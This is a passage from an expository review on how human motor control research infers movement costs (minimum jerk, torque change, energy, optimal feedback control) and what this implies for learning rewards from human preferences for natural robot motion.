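# What human motor control says about learning rewards for natural robot motion

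## Movement costs, learned rewards and the terms they share

Motor control is the study of how the nervous system moves the body. Its central puzzle is why people move so consistently when they could move in so many ways. A hand can reach for a cup along infinitely many paths and at any number of speeds, with different combinations of shoulder, elbow and wrist movement. Yet in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of computational models of movement, Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) point out that one person repeats a reach in much the same way, and that different people's reaches look alike too.

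For four decades movement scientists have tried to work out what people minimise when they settle on a way of moving, which may be effort, jerkiness, error or some mixture. Robot builders now have a similar problem. They want machines whose motion looks natural but cannot write down what "natural" means, so they try to learn it, often by asking people which of two motions is better. Both groups end up with a rule that scores movements, but they get it from different evidence, and the two rules may not agree.

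### Many possible movements, one usual one

Redundancy means that a body can do the same task through infinitely many different movements. The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein traced the basic difficulty of coordination to the "extreme abundance" of degrees of freedom, the independent ways the joints can move. Morasso (2022), in *A Vexing Question in Motor Control*, finds redundancy at several levels. The body has more joints and muscles than most tasks need. The hand can follow different paths, or the same path with different timing. Because there are many more muscles than degrees of freedom, the nervous system can also produce the same movement with different patterns of muscle activity.

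Sometimes the goal is redundant as well. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) had 20 people look at a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, close their eyes and quickly touch it with a fingertip. They could touch it at any height, but 18 of them kept returning to a preferred stretch of the bar, and its location depended on the arm's starting posture.

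Morasso notes that when people reach across a flat surface, the hand moves in a nearly straight line and its speed rises and falls in a single bell-shaped curve, while the joint rotations vary greatly with the starting point and direction. In *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control*, Patwardhan, Schofield and colleagues (2026) tested ten people with intact arms and three with an upper-limb difference. The participants moved a cursor either by sliding a handle or by working their forearm muscles, which an ultrasound probe imaged. The cursor's speed followed a bell-shaped curve in both cases, even when the experimenters hid the cursor, although people then landed further from the target. Three people with limb differences are too few to settle much, but the result makes it harder to attribute the curve to the mechanics of an intact arm.

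### Scoring a movement

A cost function assigns a number to a whole movement, and lower is better. If the nervous system picks the movement with the lowest cost, that would explain how it chooses one reach from the infinitely many that redundancy allows. People's reaches would then look alike because people have similar arms and similar costs.

The cost account is one of several. Morasso prefers a model in which the target acts like a force field pulling on an internal model of the body. This pull determines how the joints move, without any search for the best trajectory. Others hold that the brain combines a small set of ready-made muscle patterns. Optimal feedback control is a version of the cost account in which the brain also corrects the movement as it unfolds. Morasso considers it "excellent for accurately fitting the experimental data" but of little use for understanding how the brain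 might do the optimising. His complaint is fair and applies to costs generally, because a cost can describe a movement very well without corresponding to anything the nervous system computes.

Direct optimal control means computing the movement that minimises a chosen cost, given a model of the arm, a start and a goal. Scientists then compare that movement with recordings. One well-known candidate cost penalises jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, which favours smooth motion. Inverse optimal control means inferring the cost from recorded movements, on the assumption that those movements minimise it. Berret, Darlot and colleagues (2008) remark in *The Inactivation Principle* that the inverse method is reputed to be harder, and that most studies of arm movement had used the direct one.

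An inverse method cannot search through every conceivable cost, so researchers choose some candidates in advance. These are the basis costs: the mechanical energy of a movement, say, or the jerk of the hand, or the change in torque at the joints. The method then looks for weights, the numbers by which to multiply the basis costs before adding them up. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, write the sum in what is now the usual way:

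C(x) = w₁C₁(x) + w₂C₂(x) + … + wₘCₘ(x)

Here x is a movement, C₁ to Cₘ are the basis costs, and w₁ to wₘ are their non-negative weights. A composite cost is a sum in which several basis costs have nonzero weights. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles the cost of every movement without changing which movement is best. Bečanović and colleagues therefore make the weights add up to one. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues fixed one of their eight weights at one and let the other seven vary.

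A simple example illustrates both direct and inverse optimal control. Suppose a person can make only two reaches. The low-energy reach has an energy cost of 2 and a jerk cost of 6, while the smooth reach has an energy cost of 5 and a jerk cost of 2. If energy has weight w and jerk has weight 1 − w, the total cost is 6 − 4w for the low-energy reach and 2 + 3w for the smooth one. The low-energy reach therefore has the lower total cost when w is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. Direct optimal control starts with a value of w and predicts the reach. Inverse optimal control starts with the observed reach and infers w, but seeing a person make the low-energy reach shows only that w is above 0.57. Real arms can make a continuum of movements, so real data can narrow the range much further.

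The choice of candidate costs matters as much as the fitting, because an inverse method will return the best available weights even if the list of candidates omits the cost that people really minimise, supposing there is one. Bečanović and colleagues propose checking the list by measuring the distance between the recorded movement and the nearest movement that some choice of weights would make optimal. If that distance is large, no weights will fit the movement well, and the researcher needs a different list.

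Machine learning calls the backward inference inverse reinforcement learning and works with rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. The other difference is that inverse reinforcement learning usually treats behaviour as noisily optimal, meaning that people make good movements more often than bad ones and the probability of a movement falls exponentially as its cost rises. The two traditions now overlap a good deal. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to human reaching, using seven candidate costs from the motor control literature and weights that may change between phases of the movement. The paper questions whether people stick to a single cost even during one simple reach.

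### Learning a reward from comparisons

Robot builders can also learn a reward from people who watch motions instead of people who perform them. Each data point is a preference comparison, a person's choice of the better of two motions. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips and picks one, calls them equally good, or says they can't be compared. The researchers then train a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that predicts these choices.

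To get from choices to rewards, the model needs some assumption about how the two connect. Most researchers use the Bradley-Terry rule, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power of the reward r, this becomes:

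P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. When the two motions have equal rewards, the chance that people prefer A is 50%. When A's reward is higher by 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 2, about 88%. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of one beating the other in the same way. Adding ten to the reward of every motion would change no prediction, because the predictions depend only on differences in reward.

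Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the person's actual choice. If the network gave A a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. When the person chose B, the next adjustment moves the two rewards closer together.

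What the reward measures depends on the judges' task. For *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons on about 12,000 pairs of rollouts, which are recorded runs of a robot or simulated body under a given controller. In each pair, two controllers made the same simulated humanoid imitate the same human motion for up to five seconds. The judges, six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics, first decided whether either humanoid had lost its balance or failed to finish. If neither had, they compared jitter, foot sliding, consistency of locomotion and whole-body naturalness, in that order. Because naturalness came last, the resulting score rewards staying upright and making clean contact with the ground, both sensible goals for a humanoid, at least as much as looking natural.

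The Bradley-Terry rule has a close relative in the movement sciences. Under the assumption of noisy optimality, the probability of a movement falls exponentially with its cost. For a person choosing between just two movements, this assumption gives the formula above, with the difference in cost replacing the difference in reward and the sign reversed. Because the mathematics is the same, telling the two inferences apart requires knowing whose choices were used as data.

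### Four words for good motion

"Natural" is a loose word, so here naturalness means observers' judgement that a motion looks right for that body and task. Human-likeness means their judgement that a person could have made the motion. A four-legged robot can trot naturally without being human-like. Some surveys measure the two separately. *Assessing Similarity Measures for the Evaluation of Human-Robot Motion Correspondence* (2024), for example, had people rate robot motion on one scale from "fake" to "natural" and another from "machinelike" to "humanlike". Researchers collect such judgements with rating scales, pairwise comparisons or the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of scales for people's impressions of robots. According to *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot handwriting, earlier work of this kind indicates that perceived naturalness depends on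 speed and force as well as on the path.

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) define predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer would expect, given the goal, and legible motion as motion that lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the goal. The two involve opposite inferences, from goal to motion and from motion to goal. Dragan and Srinivasa compare predictable motion to the everyday scrawl in a person's diary, and legible motion to the careful handwriting the same person uses for a stranger.

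In their main example, a robot hand reaches for a green object with a red one nearby. If the hand goes straight to the green object, it moves as someone who knows the goal would expect. With a smooth, bell-shaped speed profile, it might well look natural and human-like too. But the motion is not legible, because for the first part of the reach the hand could be heading for either object. If the hand swings out on the side away from the red object, an observer can tell early on which object it is reaching for, but nobody would have predicted that path.

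### What movers do and what watchers say

Movement scientists infer a cost from what the mover does, whereas preference learning infers a reward from what a watcher or user says. There is reason to expect the two to diverge, because the mover feels the effort and fatigue of a movement and the watcher does not. The watcher cannot feel the torque at the mover's elbow, for example, so a cost that matters a great deal to the mover may be hard to see.

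Roboticists have often avoided this problem by assuming that the observer and the robot share a cost function. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) call this assumption convenient but restrictive, because people's expectations rarely take the form of an explicit cost function and an observer need not mentally rerun the robot's optimiser. They suggest collecting the motions that a person "would choose or endorse" for a task and treating them as evidence of what that person would find predictable. But this phrase combines mover's data (the motions someone would choose to make) with observer's data (the motions they would endorse in a robot).

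There is also a reason to expect some agreement between the mover's costs and observers' judgements. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, attributes people's sensitivity to predictable motion to the regularities in human movement. People have watched others move all their lives, and if their taste comes from that experience, their judgements may indirectly reflect the mover's costs.

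Data from movers and data from observers are both imperfect. Scientists interpret the mover's data using a simplified model of the body, and the measurements contain errors that, Bečanović and colleagues note, can amount to several degrees at the hip during walking. The observer's data depend on what the observer thinks of the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm placing coloured shapes in holes, and told them to step in when they saw fit. The arm's planned motion would succeed in 75% of trials for some participants and in only 25% for others. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. A correction is not a preference comparison, but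 both are an observer's judgment of a motion, and a learning algorithm that treated these judgments as accurate would have drawn the wrong conclusions.

How much motor control can tell a robot builder about learned rewards therefore depends on four questions. One is whether the cost or reward can be recovered from data. A cost or reward is identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to one answer. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues point out that models with quite different costs predict the nearly straight path of a reach about equally well, so such paths do little to identify the cost.

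Another question is whether a cost found in one task or body holds in another. In *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) observe that researchers tend to present a cost that fits the data well as the cause of the behaviour, which commits them to the claim that it will predict new behaviour. A cost is task-specific if it fits one task but fails or changes in the next. A robot builder also has to consider whether a cost found in human arms holds for a robot's arm.

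Another question is whether observers prefer the motion that movers' costs predict. If they don't, a robot using a perfectly recovered human cost could still move in ways that people dislike. The last question is whether natural motion also shows what a robot intends. The straight reach for the green object suggests that it sometimes won't, at least when a red one is beside it.

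## The view that one general cost shapes human movement

Some movement scientists think that one cost, the same for every reach, explains why people move as they do. They disagree about which cost it is, and those who propose a new one usually cite movements that an older one predicted incorrectly. Still, Todorov judges in *Optimality principles in sensorimotor control* that models of this kind "have explained more empirical phenomena than any other class".

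### Minimum jerk

In 1985 Flash and Hogan proposed that the hand moves to its target with as little jerk as possible. Their cost is the squared jerk of the hand, added up over the whole movement. Uno, Kawato and Suzuki (1989), in *Formation and Control of Optimal Trajectory in Human Multijoint Arm Movement*, write it as:

C_J = ½ ∫₀ᵀ [(d³x/dt³)² + (d³y/dt³)²] dt

Here x and y are the hand's coordinates on a flat surface and T is the duration of the movement. Because jerk is squared, it adds to the cost in either direction, and one violent jolt adds more than several mild ones.

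The x and y coordinates contribute separately to the cost, so we can find the best movement for x alone. Suppose x(t) is the best movement, and add a small wobble εη(t) that leaves the position, velocity and acceleration at both ends unchanged. The cost changes by ε∫x‴η‴dt, plus a term in ε² that cannot be negative. The integral must be zero, because otherwise a small wobble with the right sign would lower the cost. Integrating by parts three times turns the integral into −∫x⁽⁶⁾η dt, where x⁽⁶⁾ is the sixth derivative of x. This can be zero for every possible wobble only if x⁽⁶⁾ is zero throughout, so x(t) is a polynomial of degree five or less.

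A fifth-order polynomial has six coefficients. A reach supplies six conditions to fix them, because the hand starts at one known place and stops at another, with zero velocity and zero acceleration at both. Let s be the elapsed time as a fraction of the duration, x₀ the starting position and D the distance to the target. The conditions at the start remove the terms in s and s², and the conditions at the end fix the other three:

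x(s) = x₀ + D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

Shadmehr and Wise give the formula in the same form in their supplementary documents for *Computational Neurobiology of Reaching and Pointing*. Differentiating it gives the speed, (D/T) × 30s²(1 − s)², which rises and falls symmetrically. For a 30 cm reach that takes 0.6 seconds, the mean speed D/T is 0.5 m/s. At the midpoint, 30s²(1 − s)² is 30/16, or 1.875, so the peak speed is 0.94 m/s. The hand starts slowly, covering only about 3 cm in the first quarter of the time. Since y follows the same function of time as x, the path is a straight line.

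The formula has no weights to fit, so the predicted peak speed is 1.875 times the mean for every reach, whatever its length, direction or duration. According to Uno and colleagues, Flash and Hogan found that the formula agreed well with reaches in front of the body and with curved movements through a via-point, a spot the hand has to pass through.

However, minimum jerk can't explain how long a movement takes. The lowest cost of a straight reach is 360D²/T⁵, where D is the distance and T is the duration, so a slower reach always has a lower cost. Halving the duration multiplies the cost by 32.

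### Costs that depend on the arm

Uno and colleagues found it "very strange" that the best movement should not depend on the length of the arm, the load in the hand or any outside force. They proposed penalising changes in torque, the turning force at a joint:

C_T = ½ ∫₀ᵀ [(dτ₁/dt)² + … + (dτₙ/dt)²] dt

where τ₁ to τₙ are the torques. When the arm is nearly still, torque is proportional to acceleration, so this cost is a close relative of jerk. Once the arm is moving, the forearm and upper arm exert forces on each other, and the movement with the least torque change depends on their masses and on the arm's posture. There is no neat formula for it. Uno and colleagues computed it step by step for a model arm with two joints.

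For ordinary reaches in front of the body, the two costs predict almost the same movement. Uno and colleagues therefore tested movements for which the predictions differ. Participants held a handle that moved over a flat surface, with their arm out of sight. One movement was a long sweep from a posture with the arm stretched out sideways to a target in front of the body. Minimum jerk predicts a straight path here, as it always does, while minimum torque change predicts a gently convex one. The 16 participants' paths were almost all gently curved. A few people sometimes moved in a fairly straight line, but nobody's path curved the opposite way.

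In another test, people moved between two targets through a via-point, which lay either beyond the straight line between the targets or at the mirror-image position nearer the body. Minimum jerk predicts mirror-image paths with the same speeds. Minimum torque change predicts one speed peak on the far route and two on the near one, and people's movements showed this difference.

Uno and colleagues also attached a spring to the hand, with a pull that varied between about 3 and 10 newtons along the predicted path. Minimum jerk predicts the same straight reach with or without the spring. People's first attempts varied, but with practice they settled on a curved path much like the one that minimum torque change predicts.

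Uno and colleagues accept that the spring results might arise because people plan a straight path and the arm fails to follow it, but they doubt that this could explain the via-point results. They rely more on the shapes of plotted curves than on any measure of fit, though the difference between one peak and two is easy enough to see.

Berret and colleagues chose a cost based on mechanical energy. A muscle does positive work when it speeds the arm up and negative work when it slows the arm down. If added, the two would cancel, even though the muscle uses energy in both cases. Absolute work counts both as positive, so for a single joint the cost builds up at a rate of |torque × angular velocity|. They also added a term for squared acceleration, so their cost is strictly a composite, but its distinctive predictions come from the work term.

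The most distinctive prediction is that the muscles should switch off in the middle of a fast movement. If the cost were squared torque, a tiny torque would add almost nothing to it, so the best torque would pass through zero for only an instant as the arm changed from speeding up to braking. Absolute work has a kink at zero, so even a tiny torque adds to the cost in proportion to its size, and it adds the most when the arm is moving fastest. Around the middle of a quick movement, the benefit of pushing or braking is too small to justify the added work, so the best torque stays at exactly zero for a short period. Berret and colleagues prove that this must happen whenever the movement is fast enough, and they call the result the Inactivation Principle.

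They then recorded the electrical activity of arm and shoulder muscles while people pointed quickly up and down. When people moved a straight arm upwards, the opposing muscles fell silent together for about 30 milliseconds. This silence was clear in 85% of trials, but less clear on the way down. Speed also peaked earlier in upward movements (42% of the way through) than in downward ones (54%). The model predicted 47% and 53%, which matches the pattern but underestimates the shift on the way up. Minimum jerk, which ignores gravity, predicts no difference.

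Berret and colleagues also prove a converse. If people's movements minimise some cost added up over time, and those movements contain such silences, then the cost must have a kink at zero torque. That would rule out jerk, torque change and every other smooth cost. But the proof assumes that people minimise something, and Berret and colleagues acknowledge that the nervous system might simply switch the muscles off in mid-movement.

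### Smoothness as a by-product of accuracy

None of these costs explains very well why people should care about smoothness. Jerk and torque change are also hard for a nervous system to estimate, and harder still to add up over a whole movement. In 1998 Harris and Wolpert proposed that people try to be accurate, and that their movements are smooth as a result.

The motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive the muscles, are noisy, and the noise grows with the strength of the command. The standard deviation of their firing is roughly 10 to 25% of the mean. Fast movements need strong commands, so they are noisier. If the noise were the same for every command, the fastest possible movement would be the most accurate, because errors would have less time to build up.

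A simplified example shows why noise that grows with the command favours smooth movement. Suppose a hand can travel 10 cm in a single burst or in ten bursts of 1 cm, and each burst has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of its size. With the single burst, the error in the hand's final position has a standard deviation of 1 cm. The small bursts have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm each, and since independent errors partly cancel, the total is √10 × 0.1, or about 0.32 cm. Spreading out the command therefore makes the hand about three times as accurate. A real arm has inertia, so the best command isn't perfectly even, but any abrupt change in speed needs a strong command, which adds noise.

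Under minimum variance, the best commands for a movement of a given duration minimise the spread of the hand's position just after it arrives. In a model arm, these commands produce the familiar bell-shaped speed curve. Doubling or halving the arm's inertia, viscosity or muscle response times hardly changes the curve, which may be why people with different arms move alike.

The theory can also explain how long movements take. Under Fitts's law, the time to hit a target is a + b log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance, W is the target's width, and a and b are constants. A narrower target allows less spread, so the commands must be weaker and the movement longer. Harris and Wolpert's simulations reproduce this law, as well as the way people slow down on tight bends when they draw an ellipse. People's speed rises roughly with the cube root of the curve's radius, a power of 0.33, and the simulated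 power was 0.32. People can see and feel where the hand ends up, so they could learn the best commands from practice without calculating jerk.

### A rule for corrections instead of a path

Each of these costs picks out one best movement, but it is less clear how a person should respond when something knocks the arm off course. People also never repeat a movement exactly. Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, set out to explain how people reliably achieve a goal with movements that differ in detail. They proposed that people optimise a feedback rule, which gives the next command for any situation the arm might be in. The nervous system estimates the situation from the senses and applies the rule moment by moment, without a planned path to return to.

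The cost of a rule has two parts, one for errors that matter to the task and one for effort. In Todorov and Jordan's simulations, the cost at each moment is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where x is the state of the arm (its position and velocity, for instance) and u is the command. Q and R are tables of weights that set how much each error and each command adds to the cost.

The best rule corrects only deviations that interfere with the task. Todorov and Jordan call this the minimal intervention principle in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*. Correcting a harmless deviation takes effort, gains nothing and, because noise grows with the command, may well introduce a new error. They count a deviation as harmless if it doesn't change the cost-to-go, which is the lowest cost a person can expect to incur from now until the end of the movement. They show that the best rule leaves such deviations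 alone, resists those that raise the cost-to-go, and even amplifies those that lower it.

Noise pushes the arm in every direction, but the corrections remove only the errors that affect the task, so variability builds up in directions that don't affect it. Todorov and Jordan simulated two points that started 20 cm apart and had to stop at the same place, wherever that was. The points always stopped close together, but their meeting place varied a lot between attempts.

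Diedrichsen (2007), in *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation*, tested the theory by changing the task while keeping the movement the same. People reached with both hands at once. In one condition, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, the hands together moved a single cursor, shown halfway between them, to a single target. On randomly chosen trials, a force pushed one hand.

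Suppose the force pushes the left hand 2 cm to the left, which moves the shared cursor 1 cm. To return the cursor to its course, the left hand can move back 2 cm by itself, or both hands can move 1 cm to the right. If effort grows with the square of the correction, the total effort is 2², or 4, for the left hand alone and 1² + 1², or 2, for both hands together. With separate cursors, moving the right hand would only push its own cursor off course. The best rule should therefore share the correction between the hands when they control one cursor, but not when each hand controls its own.

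People did what the theory predicts. Only the pushed hand corrected when there were two cursors, but both hands corrected when there was one, and Diedrichsen could detect this correction as early as 190 milliseconds after the start. People also learned from the push in the same way. On the next movement, both hands adapted if they had shared a cursor, and otherwise only the pushed hand did.

In a later version of the experiment, reported in *Flexible Switching of Feedback Control Mechanisms*, the movements took about 723 milliseconds and the force initially pushed the hand about 17 degrees off course. Neither figure differed significantly between the two tasks, so people probably were not moving faster or stiffening their arms in one of them.

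Results from experiments with wide and narrow targets are less clear. A sideways error matters less when the target is wide, so people should correct it less. In *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching*, researchers vibrated people's arm muscles to make them feel longer than they were. Corrections were 34 to 37% smaller for wide targets, but the simplest reading of minimal intervention predicts no correction at all. One explanation is that some fast reflexes don't depend on the task. Another is that the hand still has to come to rest at a wide target, and stopping a sideways drift early takes less effort than stopping it late. The second explanation reconciles the result with the theory but makes the theory harder to test, because a partial correction no longer counts against it.

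A result from *Parallel Specification of Visuomotor Feedback Gains during Bimanual Reaching to Independent Goals* fits this view less well. People reached for two separate targets, one with each hand, and each hand corrected more strongly when its own target was narrow. But each hand also corrected more strongly when the other hand's target was narrow, which should have made no difference. This second effect was statistically much weaker (an F value of 10.4, against 99.9 for the hand's own target), but it suggests that people don't keep the two tasks completely separate.

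People can also change the rule during a reach. According to *Continuous evaluation of cost-to-go for flexible reaching control and online decisions*, earlier experiments found that people do so within 150 milliseconds of a change in the target. In *Continuous Tracking of Task Parameters Tunes Reaching Control Online*, the target's width changed gradually while people reached, and their response to a push depended on how quickly the width was changing.

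These findings fit the idea of one general cost only if the penalty for an error can depend on the task, so that one-cursor and two-cursor tasks have different costs. Optimal feedback control is still general in the sense that people always do the task while limiting effort, but nobody can derive a prediction from it without first specifying the task.

### A ready-made reward with few parameters

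A general cost appeals to roboticists because it would remove most of the learning. Minimum jerk with its sign reversed is a complete reward for reaching. It needs only a start, an end and a duration, so nobody has to collect preference comparisons or train a reward model. Minimum torque change also needs the lengths and masses of the robot's arm, so it would move a heavy arm differently from a light one. Uno and colleagues recommended their method for industrial robots. A robot can solve the equations approximately by repeating a movement and measuring the results. Each solution takes 3n + 1 runs for an arm with n joints, or seven for a two-joint arm.

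Under optimal feedback control, a designer would reward the robot for doing the task and penalize it for effort, in the simplest case with a single number to balance the two. The theory also gives a reason not to make robots follow recorded human movements too closely, because following a path adds terms to the cost function that the task doesn't need. Todorov and Jordan show that when the weight on one term falls and the weights on the others rise, the best controller does worse on that term. A robot that has to stay on a path will therefore generally do the task less well than one that is free to leave it.

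The original proposals did not test whether any of these rewards would make a robot look natural to people. Minimum variance gives a reason for doubt, though this is an inference from the theory and not a finding about robots. If people move smoothly because the noise in their motor neurons grows with the command, then a robot whose motor noise did not grow this way would, by Harris and Wolpert's reasoning, be most accurate when it moved as fast and abruptly as its motors allowed. A roboticist who wanted human smoothness would have to build human-like motor noise into the robot's objective or go back to penalising jerk.

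### Telling the costs apart

Ordinary reaches, with their nearly straight paths and bell-shaped speed profiles, provide little evidence for any particular cost, since even a penalty on the hand's acceleration fits horizontal reaches fairly well. Critics can raise this objection to every proposal here.

Supporters can reply that the average of many undisturbed reaches is the wrong evidence, because two theories may predict the same average but different variation across repeated movements, or different responses to a push. Suppose a hand must pass through two via-points on its way to a target. If people were following a planned path, they would correct errors along its whole length. Under optimal feedback control, the movements should vary least at the via-points and more between them, and making one via-point smaller should reduce the variability there. Todorov and Jordan report an experiment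 whose results closely matched this prediction.

Such evidence distinguishes a feedback rule from a planned path better than it identifies the cost behind the rule. In Diedrichsen's experiment, a penalty on squared effort would explain why people share the correction between their hands. Noise that grows with the command would also explain it, even with no penalty on effort, because two small commands add less noise than one large one. People would have no reason to share the correction only if the effort penalty were proportional to the correction and the noise were constant.

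The costs have also tended to do best on movements that their supporters chose. Minimum jerk predicts movements in front of the body well, and minimum torque change does so for movements with springs and sideways sweeps. But Berret and colleagues, who concentrated on fast vertical movements, note that minimum torque change sometimes predicts two peaks in speed where people produce one. A fairer test would compare many costs on the same task, as Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues did with eight costs in the bar-reaching experiment.

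## The view that people combine several costs

Some movement scientists suggest that people trade off several costs rather than minimize a single one. For example, a person might accept a slightly jerkier reach if it saves enough energy. Supporters of this view think they can apply inverse optimal control to recorded movements to infer how much weight people give each cost.

A combination of costs can explain things that no single cost explains. Minimum jerk alone always favours a slower reach, but suppose that people also dislike spending time. The total cost of a straight reach of length D and duration T is then 360D²/T⁵ + vT, where v is the weight on time. The first term penalises fast reaches and the second penalises slow ones. The total is lowest when T⁶ = 1800D²/v, so a reach of twice the distance should take about 26% longer. *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement*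 proposes a similar trade-off between time, kinetic energy and jerk for fast movements, on the grounds that no single cost is enough.

It is fairly clear that people balance the demands of a task against the demands on the body. For example, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues note that pointing more accurately without taking longer makes people tense opposing muscles, which uses more energy. When they ran their bar-reaching experiment, nobody had established whether people also combine several costs of the body, such as energy and smoothness.

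### From a recording to a set of weights

The standard way to find the weights is a bilevel procedure, which solves one optimisation problem inside another. Researchers guess a set of weights and compute the movement that minimises the composite cost. They measure how far this movement is from the recorded one, adjust the weights to reduce the distance, and repeat until they can't reduce it further.

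Suppose a person touches a bar 12 cm above a mark. The energy cost is h², where h is the height above the mark in centimetres, so it is lowest at the mark. The smoothness cost is (h − 20)², which is lowest 20 cm above the mark. If smoothness has a weight of 1 and energy has a weight of v, the total cost is lowest at h = 20/(1 + v). A first guess of v = 1 gives 10 cm, which is too low. Lowering v to 0.5 gives 13.3 cm, which is too high. A few further guesses lead to v = 2/3, which gives 12 cm.

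The example fixes one weight at 1 because only the ratio between the weights matters. If both could vary, the search would have no single answer. Berret and colleagues fixed the weight on joint acceleration. This would have been a bad choice if people did not minimise joint acceleration at all, because the other weights would have had to grow without limit to make it negligible. The remedy would be to set that weight to zero and fix another. *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions* avoids the problem by making the weights add up to one.

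The answer also depends on how researchers measure the distance between two movements. Suppose v = 2/3 gives the right height on the bar, but v = 2 best fits the curve of the person's path. A researcher who measures only height will conclude that v is 2/3, one who measures only curvature will conclude that it is 2, and one who measures both will get a value in between. With real data, the choice of measure always matters to some extent. It would matter much less if the model of the arm were exact, the list of candidate costs complete and the recording perfect, because the same weights would then fit every feature of the movement.

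Berret and colleagues therefore used two measures. The main one combined errors in the position and curvature of the fingertip's path. The other used a statistical model of each person's repeated reaches to penalise mismatches only where the person had moved consistently.

The procedure is slow because each new guess at the weights requires solving the control problem again for every starting posture, and a single evaluation could take a few minutes. The computed movements are also approximate, so the distance can jump slightly as the weights change, and a search that relies on its slope may move in the wrong direction. Berret and colleagues used a search that needs no slopes and solved roughly 10,000 control problems to fit all the participants.

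In *Cost Function Determination for Human Lifting Motion via the Bilevel Optimization Technology*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2022) keep the nested search but adjust the weights with particle swarm optimisation, in which many guesses move at once towards the best ones found so far. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) instead search for the weights and the movement together. For a simulated two-joint arm, this cut the average computation time from 8.2 seconds to about half a second, and unlike some earlier shortcuts, it still worked when the recordings were noisy.

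### Why a bar separates the costs

Reaching for a target point fixes where the hand starts and stops, so two costs can predict different routes and timing but not different endpoints. If the target is a bar, they can also predict different endpoints.

An arm with two 30 cm segments might reach for a vertical bar 51 cm in front of the shoulder. The upper arm starts straight down, with the forearm pointing forward. The hand's jerk is lowest if it takes the shortest path to the bar. That path is horizontal, so the hand should touch the bar 30 cm below the shoulder.

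Minimising joint acceleration gives a different endpoint. For a given duration, the lowest acceleration cost of turning a joint is proportional to the square of the angle it turns through, so the best endpoint is the one with the smallest sum of squared rotations. Reaching the point 30 cm below the shoulder takes 50 degrees at the shoulder and 71 at the elbow. Raising the upper arm by about 48 degrees and straightening the elbow by about 32 brings the hand to the bar 12 cm below the shoulder, at less than half the acceleration cost. The two costs therefore predict endpoints 18 cm apart, a difference that could not appear if the target were a single point.

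Berret and colleagues placed the bar at 85% of each person's arm length and splinted the wrist, so people reached using only the shoulder and elbow. The 20 participants each made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, for a total of 2,000 movements. The reaches took about 0.7 seconds, and from most postures the fingertip followed a clearly curved path.

The researchers considered eight candidate costs. Five each penalised one quantity: the jerk of the hand, the jerk of the joint angles, the acceleration of the joint angles, torque, or changes in torque. The energy cost was the absolute work from the Inactivation Principle, and the effort cost was the total command from the motor neurons. The geodesic cost favours the shortest path through the arm's possible postures, with distance measured by kinetic energy, so a rotation that moves a lot of mass counts as longer than one that moves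 little.

### Energy and joint smoothness

On average, energy made up about 40% of the total fitted cost and joint smoothness about 35%. The smoothness figure combines the acceleration and jerk of the joints, which are too similar for the method to tell apart. Hand jerk, torque and the geodesic cost accounted for most of the rest, but their shares varied from person to person. Torque change and effort contributed almost nothing, although torque change had done very well in the experiments of Uno and colleagues.

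Fifteen of the 20 people clearly fitted this mixture. For two others, the method gave energy no weight, and these two had wandered up and down the bar instead of keeping to a preferred region. This match is reassuring, because moving to arbitrary heights wastes energy and the method was given only each person's average movement from each posture. The method also fitted these two people badly, with errors of 6.1 and 6.2 cm against an average of 3.6 cm for all 20, but the largest error, 6.5 cm, was for someone whose fitted cost did include energy.

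By the measure used for fitting, the best mixture of eight costs always fits at least as well as the best single cost, because a single cost is just a mixture with the other weights set to zero. Berret and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison. They reduced the mixture to energy and joint acceleration, weighted 10 to 1, and used the same weights for everybody. Then they used direct optimal control to simulate all 2,000 reaches under each model.

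The two-cost mixture came closest to people's paths overall, measured by the area between the simulated and recorded paths. Its main advantage was that it better matched the shape of the paths. From two of the postures, people's fingertips tended to arch above the straight line to the endpoint. Minimizing joint acceleration alone produced paths that sagged well below the line, and minimizing energy alone produced arches that were too high, while the mixture produced arches of about the right height.

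The way the joints moved together also suggested that energy matters. If people minimised joint acceleration alone, the shoulder and elbow would turn in exact proportion throughout the reach, but from two other postures they did not. Minimising energy alone would keep one joint still from these postures, and from one of them, eight people did turn the shoulder by less than 10 degrees. But most people showed a weaker effect than this, and the mixture again matched their movements better.

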